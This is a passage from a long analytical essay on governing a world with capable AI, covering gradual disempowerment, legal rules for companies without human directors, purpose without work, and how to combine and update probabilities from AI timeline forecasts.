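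OpenAI sells access, so it has a commercial interest in this remedy. Unlike national taxes and funds, though, access can reach countries with no data centres or AI companies of their own. A nurse in Malawi could use a foreign system to diagnose patients without her government negotiating a share of anyone's tax revenue. But if the company doubled its price, neither she nor her government would own anything they could use instead.

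## Deciding who sets the goals, who answers for results and what people do

A person with free access to a capable system still has to decide what to ask of it. Suppose, as before, that AI systems do what their owners intend and nobody uses them to cause harm. If the systems can pursue almost any goal, carrying out a plan takes little effort, so the main difficulty is choosing one.

### Choosing the goal

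At the end of his interview for Conversations with Tyler, Sam Altman had to name a question he would like an expert's help with. He asked what he should type if a superintelligence had passed its safety tests and was waiting for its first instruction. He did not have even a tentative answer.

Ordinary instructions raise the same difficulty, although he did not mean the scene literally and real systems will receive many instructions from many people. Suppose a health ministry can give its systems only one of two projects. A heart treatment would give 1,000 eighty-year-olds two more years each, and a cancer treatment would give 100 children sixty more years each. An obedient system would choose the heart treatment if told to help as many patients as possible, and the cancer treatment if told to add as many years of life as possible, since it adds 6,000 years rather than 2,000. Human researchers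 would take years to do the work, and the ministry could change its mind in that time.

Owners, markets and governments could each make such choices. Owners can decide quickly and lose money if they decide badly, but they have little reason to consider people who are not their customers. Markets let millions of people pursue different goals without agreeing on any of them, but each person's influence depends on how much they can pay. One person who will pay $1 million for a longer life has as much influence on what the systems work on as 10,000 people who can pay $100 each for a malaria vaccine.

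Governments can give everyone an equal vote and pursue goals that no customer will pay for, such as clean air. But a majority may not have a consistent goal, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the 18th century. This can happen, for example, when a town's systems can build only one thing next year and three equal groups of voters each rank the options differently.

| Voters | Favourite | Next | Last |
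|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of small children | Hospital | School | Park |
| Parents of older children | School | Park | Hospital |
| Pensioners | Park | Hospital | School |

Two thirds of the voters prefer the hospital to the school, two thirds prefer the school to the park, and two thirds prefer the park to the hospital. An instruction to build what most people want therefore doesn't settle which one to build. If the council first puts the hospital against the school and then the winner against the park, the town gets a park. If it starts with the school against the park, the town gets a hospital. Whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result, however fast the town can build.

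Altman and Pachocki expect "deciding what is worth doing" to be a key long-term role for people. They want many people to hold power, and they favour an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary. They do not explain how people who disagree about what is worth doing should reach a decision. An AI system could work out the consequences of each option or propose a compromise, but someone would still have to accept it on everyone's behalf.

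### Why institutions listen to people

Votes and property matter only while institutions honour them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control that people have because institutions can't work without them. When rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike and civil servants' refusal to cooperate brought down the new government within days. If software had run the ministries and power stations, a strike would have stopped very little.

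Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, because a loss in one area weakens people's position in the others. A firm that no longer needs workers can lobby for laws that suit automated firms, and films and news made by AI can make such laws seem normal. Even if nobody seizes power, people might grow richer while controlling less and less of what happens, or eventually lose the means to secure what they need.

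*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the process inside public bodies. Once AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and a rational institution removes it. For example, a planning office that consults residents for six weeks will look wasteful next to one whose AI system decides in an hour, even if they would have pointed out that the site floods.

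In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. Many governments that live off oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't need them for revenue, a problem economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect, since AI does not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs. For example, governments would have less reason to pay for schools, even if many parents still wanted human teachers.

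One early sign they suggest watching is the share of state revenue that comes from AI companies. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of state revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies began to supply shares as large as oil's, governments would depend much less on taxing people's pay.

The record of resource-rich states supports part of this argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The incentive to neglect people evidently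 doesn't determine what a government does. Drago and Laine accept research that attributes Oman's welfare state to its rulers' fear of revolt, but they expect surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear.

Norway is a more encouraging example for today's democracies, because it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. However, Norway still raises about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians staff its army and ministries. There is no example yet of a government that doesn't need its people's work at all.

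### Votes, property and personal AI

Pensioners are the best evidence that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, and voters often punish politicians who propose cuts. But most workers expect to become pensioners, and many have parents who already are, so pensioners have the support of people whom governments do need. A parliament can also lawfully weaken the power of votes by handing one decision after another to faster AI systems, until elections change little except who the ministers are.

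*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critical reply, relies more on property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to whoever owns capital, and the owners are people. Some people would therefore keep their influence, and the danger would be that power ends up with a few of them. Its author guesses that this concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI, is ten times as likely as obedient systems leaving everyone powerless. The guess seems reasonable to me for the leaders of the largest states and AI companies, because there are only a few dozen of them and honest AI advisers could warn them in time to coordinate. People who own no shares would have little protection. Even small shareholders need courts and police that will defend their property, and a state that no longer depends on these shareholders has less reason to pay for that.

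*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since adults would not let a ten-year-old make their decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people can depend on AI without being disempowered, provided they can still shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. A patient under anaesthetic depends entirely on the surgeon, but she agreed to the operation and can change hospitals afterwards. The comparison with a child works less well because children grow up and take over, whereas after two generations of leaving government to machines, people might no longer know how to take it back.

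Everyone could also have an AI that represents their interests, reads the small print and argues with officials. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help but not enough, because companies and states would have representatives too. Today a customer can outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. The customer's cheap AI would probably lose to a company AI that uses far more computing power. The company's AIs could also share a single strategy, while customers' AIs would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that serves their interests.

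A reader of his essay proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have these representatives debate under fixed rules, as a legislature the size of the population. This deals with unequal computing power, but only a government that already wants its citizens to have influence would set it up, so timing matters. *Position* calls for taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to pass them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, however, that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, with help from AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress, which people losing their jobs might well interrupt. But they would have to do so while their votes and strikes still had force, which is a good reason to set up at least the taxes and public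 funds early.

### Companies without people

When an AI system runs a company, as in the shop trials, someone still has to answer for what it does. Tyler Cowen asked Altman whether it should be legal to release an agent that nobody owns or can trace, perhaps with a minimum amount of capital. Altman thought it depended on how much damage the agent could do. Company law already deals with part of the problem by requiring a human director.

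Every company in the United Kingdom must have at least one human director. According to the official notes on the *Companies Act 2006*, the other directors can be companies. Britain had no such rule before that Act, whereas the United States already barred companies from serving as directors (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Software is not a legal person, so it can't be a director.

A British company can continue to exist for a while after its last human director dies or resigns, but it does so unlawfully. Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?* explains that the company is then in breach of the Companies Act, and the government may direct it to appoint a replacement. If it doesn't comply, the company and every officer at fault commit an offence.

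German law similarly requires the management of a stock corporation to be human, according to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*. It also warns that if other countries allowed AI directors, competition for companies would push Germany to consider them. According to PwC Deutschland's *Die führungslose GmbH* (2025), a limited company (GmbH) that loses its last managing director becomes *führungslos*, or leaderless. Its shareholders then receive legal notices on its behalf, so creditors can still contact the company.

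The law is less strict about owners (members or shareholders). In both countries, another company can hold all the shares. A charitable foundation, which has no owners, holds most of the shares in the German engineering company Bosch. So a company can already have no human as its ultimate owner, though people sit on the foundation's board.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to remove people completely by using a limited liability company, which needs no directors. Someone sets up the company, writes an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and resigns as its only member. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and it is uncertain whether a court would let the agreement override that rule.

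Even a strict rule requiring a human director can't make her pay attention. A director who works 2,000 hours a year and serves 500 automated companies can give each one four hours a year. British directors must use reasonable care, so a court could hold her responsible for decisions she approved without reading. That gives her a reason to check the system's work, but more checking leaves her time for fewer companies.

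Contracts that a company's software makes normally bind the company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Harm to outsiders is harder to compensate. Shareholders normally lose only what they have invested. If an automated company with $100,000 causes $2 million of damage, the victims can recover at most 5% from the company. They could also sue the director or the AI's developer, but they might have to show whether the fault lay in the model or in the instructions. Compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars, would pay victims before anyone settled that question. It would also give the insurer a reason to inspect systems that nobody at the company understands.

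### Vouching for science that nobody has followed

Scientific journals have a rule similar to the one for directors. In 2023, several leading journals decided that an AI can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. A human author has to vouch for a result even if they can no longer follow how the system reached it, as happened to Alpöge near the end of his proof.

Mathematicians have dealt with this before. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that grocers' usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. After several years, the referees were 99% sure it was correct but could not check all its computer calculations. Hales and colleagues then spent more than a decade turning it into a proof that software could check. People could then vouch for the statement and the checking program instead of every step, as with the Riemann Hypothesis.

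Medicine often relies on tests in the same way. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971. A regulator can likewise confirm that a machine-designed drug helped the patients in a trial, even if no one can explain why. Without an explanation, doctors are less sure whether the drug will help a pregnant woman or be safe with another drug, so each new use needs its own trial.

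The loss of understanding also affects the choice of goals. Funders ask physicists which questions are promising, and physicists can answer because they understand the previous results. If AI systems alone understood those results, people could still say they wanted cheaper energy or a cure for dementia, but they would have to let the systems choose the scientific questions.

### What people would do

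The comedian Theo Von told Altman in 2025 that work gives people purpose, and that this could start to disappear. According to *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Altman replied that people have always found a way to put themselves at the centre of the story and will go on feeling like "the main characters". He offered chess as evidence on Conversations with Tyler, saying that the best players don't mind that computers are far better because they care about beating the person across the board. That makes sense for chess, which never had a practical purpose, but a nurse may mind more if her patients no longer need her.

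In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology is as good as it can be and society is well governed. People there lose their jobs and also the practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill makes them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into their brain. Parents might even wonder whether a robot would be better at putting their children to bed.

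Bostrom finds several things that would still matter if people's work were no longer needed. Pleasure and beautiful experiences need no further purpose, and people can do some things for their own sake. They can also create purposes by accepting rules, as golfers do when they hit the ball to the hole instead of carrying it. Some purposes would still require a particular person, such as keeping a promise to a friend who has died. This answer is convincing for people who enjoy games or have strong ties to others, but less so for people whose satisfaction comes from being needed, since no one depends on a golfer to keep playing.

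Research on people without work gives mixed results. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their income. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had more time and the library had stopped charging. The men walked slowly and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. The women, who still ran their households, kept more of their routine.

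Poverty and the shame of being unemployed each explain part of this. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, but people don't expect pensioners to have one. If almost nobody worked, much of that shame might disappear.

People who come into money seem to manage well. Most heirs in a 1993 American study kept working, though about 18% of those who inherited more than $150,000 stopped, compared with 5% of those who inherited less than $25,000. People who won large lottery prizes in Sweden were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But all these people lived among others who worked, and they could find useful work if they wanted it. Pensioners can also look back on a career, so none of these groups shows how people would feel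 if they had never been needed.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) suggests that people could spend the time machines free up on politics. Athenian democracy depended on citizens who had time for it, partly because slaves worked for them. Modern voters have jobs, so they elect representatives to govern for them. If machines did the work, without the injustice of slavery, people could take part in government themselves, which would give them something useful to do and help them keep their influence. But how people use free time depends on institutions, as *Rules Before Oracles* acknowledges, and entertainment companies will compete for it too. Many people would also find full-time politics worse than a job.

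### A century of change in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technical progress within a decade. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his reply. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier.

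The danger is that events speed up while people still need as much time to sleep, read and persuade one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything happened ten times as fast, including thought and debate, history would take the same course in less time.

Even welcome changes could overwhelm institutions if they arrive too quickly. Suppose a parliament can deal properly with two major changes a year, such as a drug that adds ten years to most lives and upsets pension plans. If ten arrive each year, its backlog grows by eight a year and reaches 80 after a decade.

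Obedient AI could help with the backlog, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can't wait for it, either because they will arrive before the systems are good enough to solve them or because they need an agreement in advance. For example, countries may accept a plan to share power while each still fears losing the race, but the winner will have little reason to sign one afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption leads to the objection that slow institutions would also delay the changes they have to deal with. If a regulator can approve only 50 drugs a year, patients will get 50 new drugs a year even if AI designs 5,000. People would then live through much less than a century of change in the decade, and parliament would have more time to adjust.

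Regulators can delay new drugs, power stations and aircraft, which need approval. Delay works much less well for software, which can reach a billion people in weeks, or for weapons, which a government may adopt quickly because it fears that its rivals will. People also die waiting when the unapproved drug is a cure, so the public would press the regulator to go faster. With AI, the regulator might examine an application in a day. But voters would still choose a government only every four or five years, and if technology advanced ten times as fast as before, each term would contain 40 or 50 years of change at the old pace.

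## Turning the steps into probabilities

How urgently parliaments, companies and households should prepare for such changes depends on how likely the changes are and how soon they could come. One way to estimate this is to give each of the six premises a probability and combine the numbers. Doing so also shows which premise matters most.

### Multiplying the steps

Take the claim that by the end of 2035 some AI system will have run a company or a research programme autonomously. Premise 1 describes the past, so it needs no number. The later steps might get these, which are only for illustration:

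- Growth in capability continues: 0.8
- If so, skill on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended goals: 0.6
- If so, the systems are reliable, cheap and permitted enough: 0.5
- If so, the growth has gone far enough and an organisation hands over control: 0.7

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.168, so the conclusion has about a 17% chance of being true, even though each step is at least as likely as not. Including premise 6, that society changes in kind, at a probability of 0.5 would lower the total to about 8%.

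The product also depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the argument into. Four steps at 0.9 give 66%, while eight give 43%. Someone who splits "permitted" into law, insurance and customers has to make sure the three new probabilities multiply to the original one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a real example of such a chain. An AI forecasting system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. According to the system, vaccine research, the project's schedule and public adoption all had to go well, and a real fall might be impossible to confirm because the country doesn't routinely count colds. The system also described the goal as extraordinarily hard to reach without a large speed-up from AI, which leaves open how likely that speed-up is.

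### Linked steps and other routes

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. People often judge each step by itself, and the product can then be far too low. Suppose there is an even chance that training gives models general skill. If it does, the four steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.9. If it gives them only narrow skill, the probabilities are 0.65, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.5. The conclusion then has a 58% chance in the first case and 2% in the second, or 30% overall. Multiplying the average probabilities for each step, which are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, gives only 17%.

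One step can also make another less likely. Very fast growth might frighten governments into forbidding companies without human managers. If that lowers the third probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the overall chance falls from 17% to 10%.

A chain of premises describes only one route to its conclusion. Even if today's skills don't carry over, automated AI research might produce a different kind of system that has the missing judgement. Or AI managers might divide large projects among ordinary agents, as in the battery search, although Cotra thinks that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. If each of these two extra routes has a 10% chance of working when the others fail, the total rises from 17% to 33%. But a ban would block all three routes, so adding routes can't raise the total above the chance that companies get permission.

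Scott Alexander uses only two steps in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives the delay before AI actually does half of those jobs a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten. If the delay doesn't depend on the arrival date, the chance that AI does half of those jobs by 2037 is at least about 19% (half of the first 25%, plus a quarter of the next 25%). The delay and the arrival date are probably linked, though. Alexander thinks self-improvement could bring the arrival forward, and that a superintelligent AI could speed up its own adoption.

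An AI forecaster could estimate all these probabilities, but its estimates for the last three of the four steps may be less reliable. Those steps have the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", and the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such questions. That finding came about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

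### What the published forecasts refer to

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts for a *superhuman AI researcher* and for AI that can automate all white-collar work. The first milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather have only its AI systems than only a team of the world's best human researchers.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question about a "general AI system". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a stricter standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile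 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow development |
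| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involved | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI system" | Median of October 2032 | None |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the strict standard | Median of 2050 | Most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists |

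None of these events is an AI running a company. The first, third, fourth and fifth rows cover only AI research, and most of the others cover what AI could do if organisations let it. OpenAI's date is also less firm than it looks. Sam Altman called it an "internal goal" and added that the company might fail completely to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

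### Definitions, conditions and real disagreement

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a forecaster's median when that median is only a few years away. She proposes to define milestones by what would happen if people or machines disappeared from a field:

- *Adequacy*: without people, the machines still make some progress, however slow.
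- *Parity*: losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: progress would speed up if the people left, as already happens in chess.

Farming has not reached even adequacy, since tractors without people produce nothing.

Wording can change forecasts even when two definitions sound alike. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, reports a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Much of the 69-year gap must come from how people react to the wording of the question.

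Probabilities also depend on the conditions attached to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists at 80%. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40% and the overall median is later. Similarly, if a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 40% chance, the overall chance is 44%. Lifland and colleagues could then call the event likely without a slowdown, and Mowshowitz could put it under 50% overall, without disagreeing.

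Other differences remain or grow when the definitions are matched. The superhuman AI researcher is very close to Cotra's parity in AI research. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that, which puts parity later than 2027. Clark's event may require only adequacy, since a system could build its successor slowly, yet his date is also later than the AI Futures Project's. AI that beats a very good professional should be easier to build than AI that beats the top experts, but the institute's panel puts it more than 20 years later.

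Some of that gap exists because the panel, Clark and probably Cotra made their forecasts before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The rest comes from disagreement about whether AI research will speed up sharply. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects it to. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he compares AI research with mathematics, where he thinks October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade. He acknowledges that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. Someone who gives those differences more weight will forecast a much later date.

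Lifland and colleagues support their dates with several methods. Extending the recent growth in *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. A fuller model that assumes METR is right gives a median of February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

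### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the leading time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March, she thought it would exceed 100 hours, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Her January median was probably too low, but her March forecast isn't clearly better. Todd's rough estimate for November is 30 to 40 hours, which is within her January range.

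Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

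Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to the target Altman described in October 2025 would put the arrival of OpenAI's automated researcher between March 2028 and early 2033. But a rule drawn from six-month predictions may not hold over several years, and a good record of predicting what AI can do is little evidence of how fast organisations will use it.

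When the AI Futures Project graded the *AI 2027* scenario, it found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, this figure mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had at first been 80% of the prediction but had since exceeded it.

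A fair grade also has to account for how fast the scenario was meant to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as a fast outcome, at about the 80th percentile, because several of the scenario's authors expected these events years later. They therefore thought progress would most likely be slower than in the scenario.

The forecasters have since moved their estimates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change in August. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

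That last move followed surprising findings from METR. Lifland and colleagues calculate from them that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, a level the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this below 4%. Suppose METR would report such a result 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should raise it only to 14%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not. The team evidently lost confidence in its model as well, which is reasonable, but a median that moves by three years in three months should come with a wide range around it.

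### Observations that should move a forecast

Forecasters can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They asked them, for example, how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027.

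A useful threshold has to specify the kind of task and the reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a time horizon of years or decades at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a horizon of hours or days at 90% reliability. AI could therefore reach a "one-year horizon" and still change very little.

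The thresholds below are judgement calls, but each is specific enough for people who disagree to settle a bet.

| What to watch | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on a company's own tasks, without human help | Eight hours by the end of 2028 | Still under one hour at that date |
| A firm run by AI | A year of audited profit after paying for all human help, with no human rescue | By the end of 2029, such firms still lose money where similar human-run firms profit |
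| Research on questions the system chose | A leading conference accepts a quarter of its papers, with no human selection and reviewers unaware of the author | Under one in 20 by the end of 2028 |
| AI evaluations that a model designed alone | METR's staff use at least one in four | METR still finds none useful at the end of 2027 |
| A research project left to agents for a month | Progress slows by less than 25% | Progress stops |
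| Best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises by 28 points or more in 2027 | Rises by 14 points or fewer, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Liability insurance for AI-run firms | An insurer covers one without requiring people to approve its decisions | Large economies ban such firms |
| American output per hour | Grows by more than 4% a year for three years | Still grows by about 2% a year in 2030 |

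The first row allows some extra time, since going from today's roughly 17 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 17 months at the benchmark pace. The fifth row adapts Cotra's definition of full automation, in which a company that lost its technical staff would slow down by less than a quarter. She thinks today's agents would get stuck within weeks without them. The sixth row would show whether the rate of improvement also doubles in models that outsiders can test, as it did at Anthropic, where it rose from about 15 points a year to 29 on the company's own index. The last row bears only on premise 6, and the insurance row mainly on premise 4.

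How far an observation should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the observation is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A 17% chance means odds of about one to five. Suppose a year of audited profit has a 50% chance of happening by 2029 if AI-run organisations are coming by 2035, and a 10% chance if they are not. Seeing that profit would multiply the odds by five and raise the forecast to 50%, while not seeing it by 2029 would lower the forecast to 10%. Now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, another famous proof might be only 1.1 times as likely if the conclusion is true, which would raise the forecast from 17% to 18%.

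Two observations with the same cause should not both count in full. If a single new model designs evaluations that METR uses and also reaches an eight-hour horizon at OpenAI, the first success made the second more likely. Multiplying the odds by five for each result would raise the forecast from 17% to 83%. If the second result multiplies the odds by only 1.5 once the first is known, the forecast rises to 60%.
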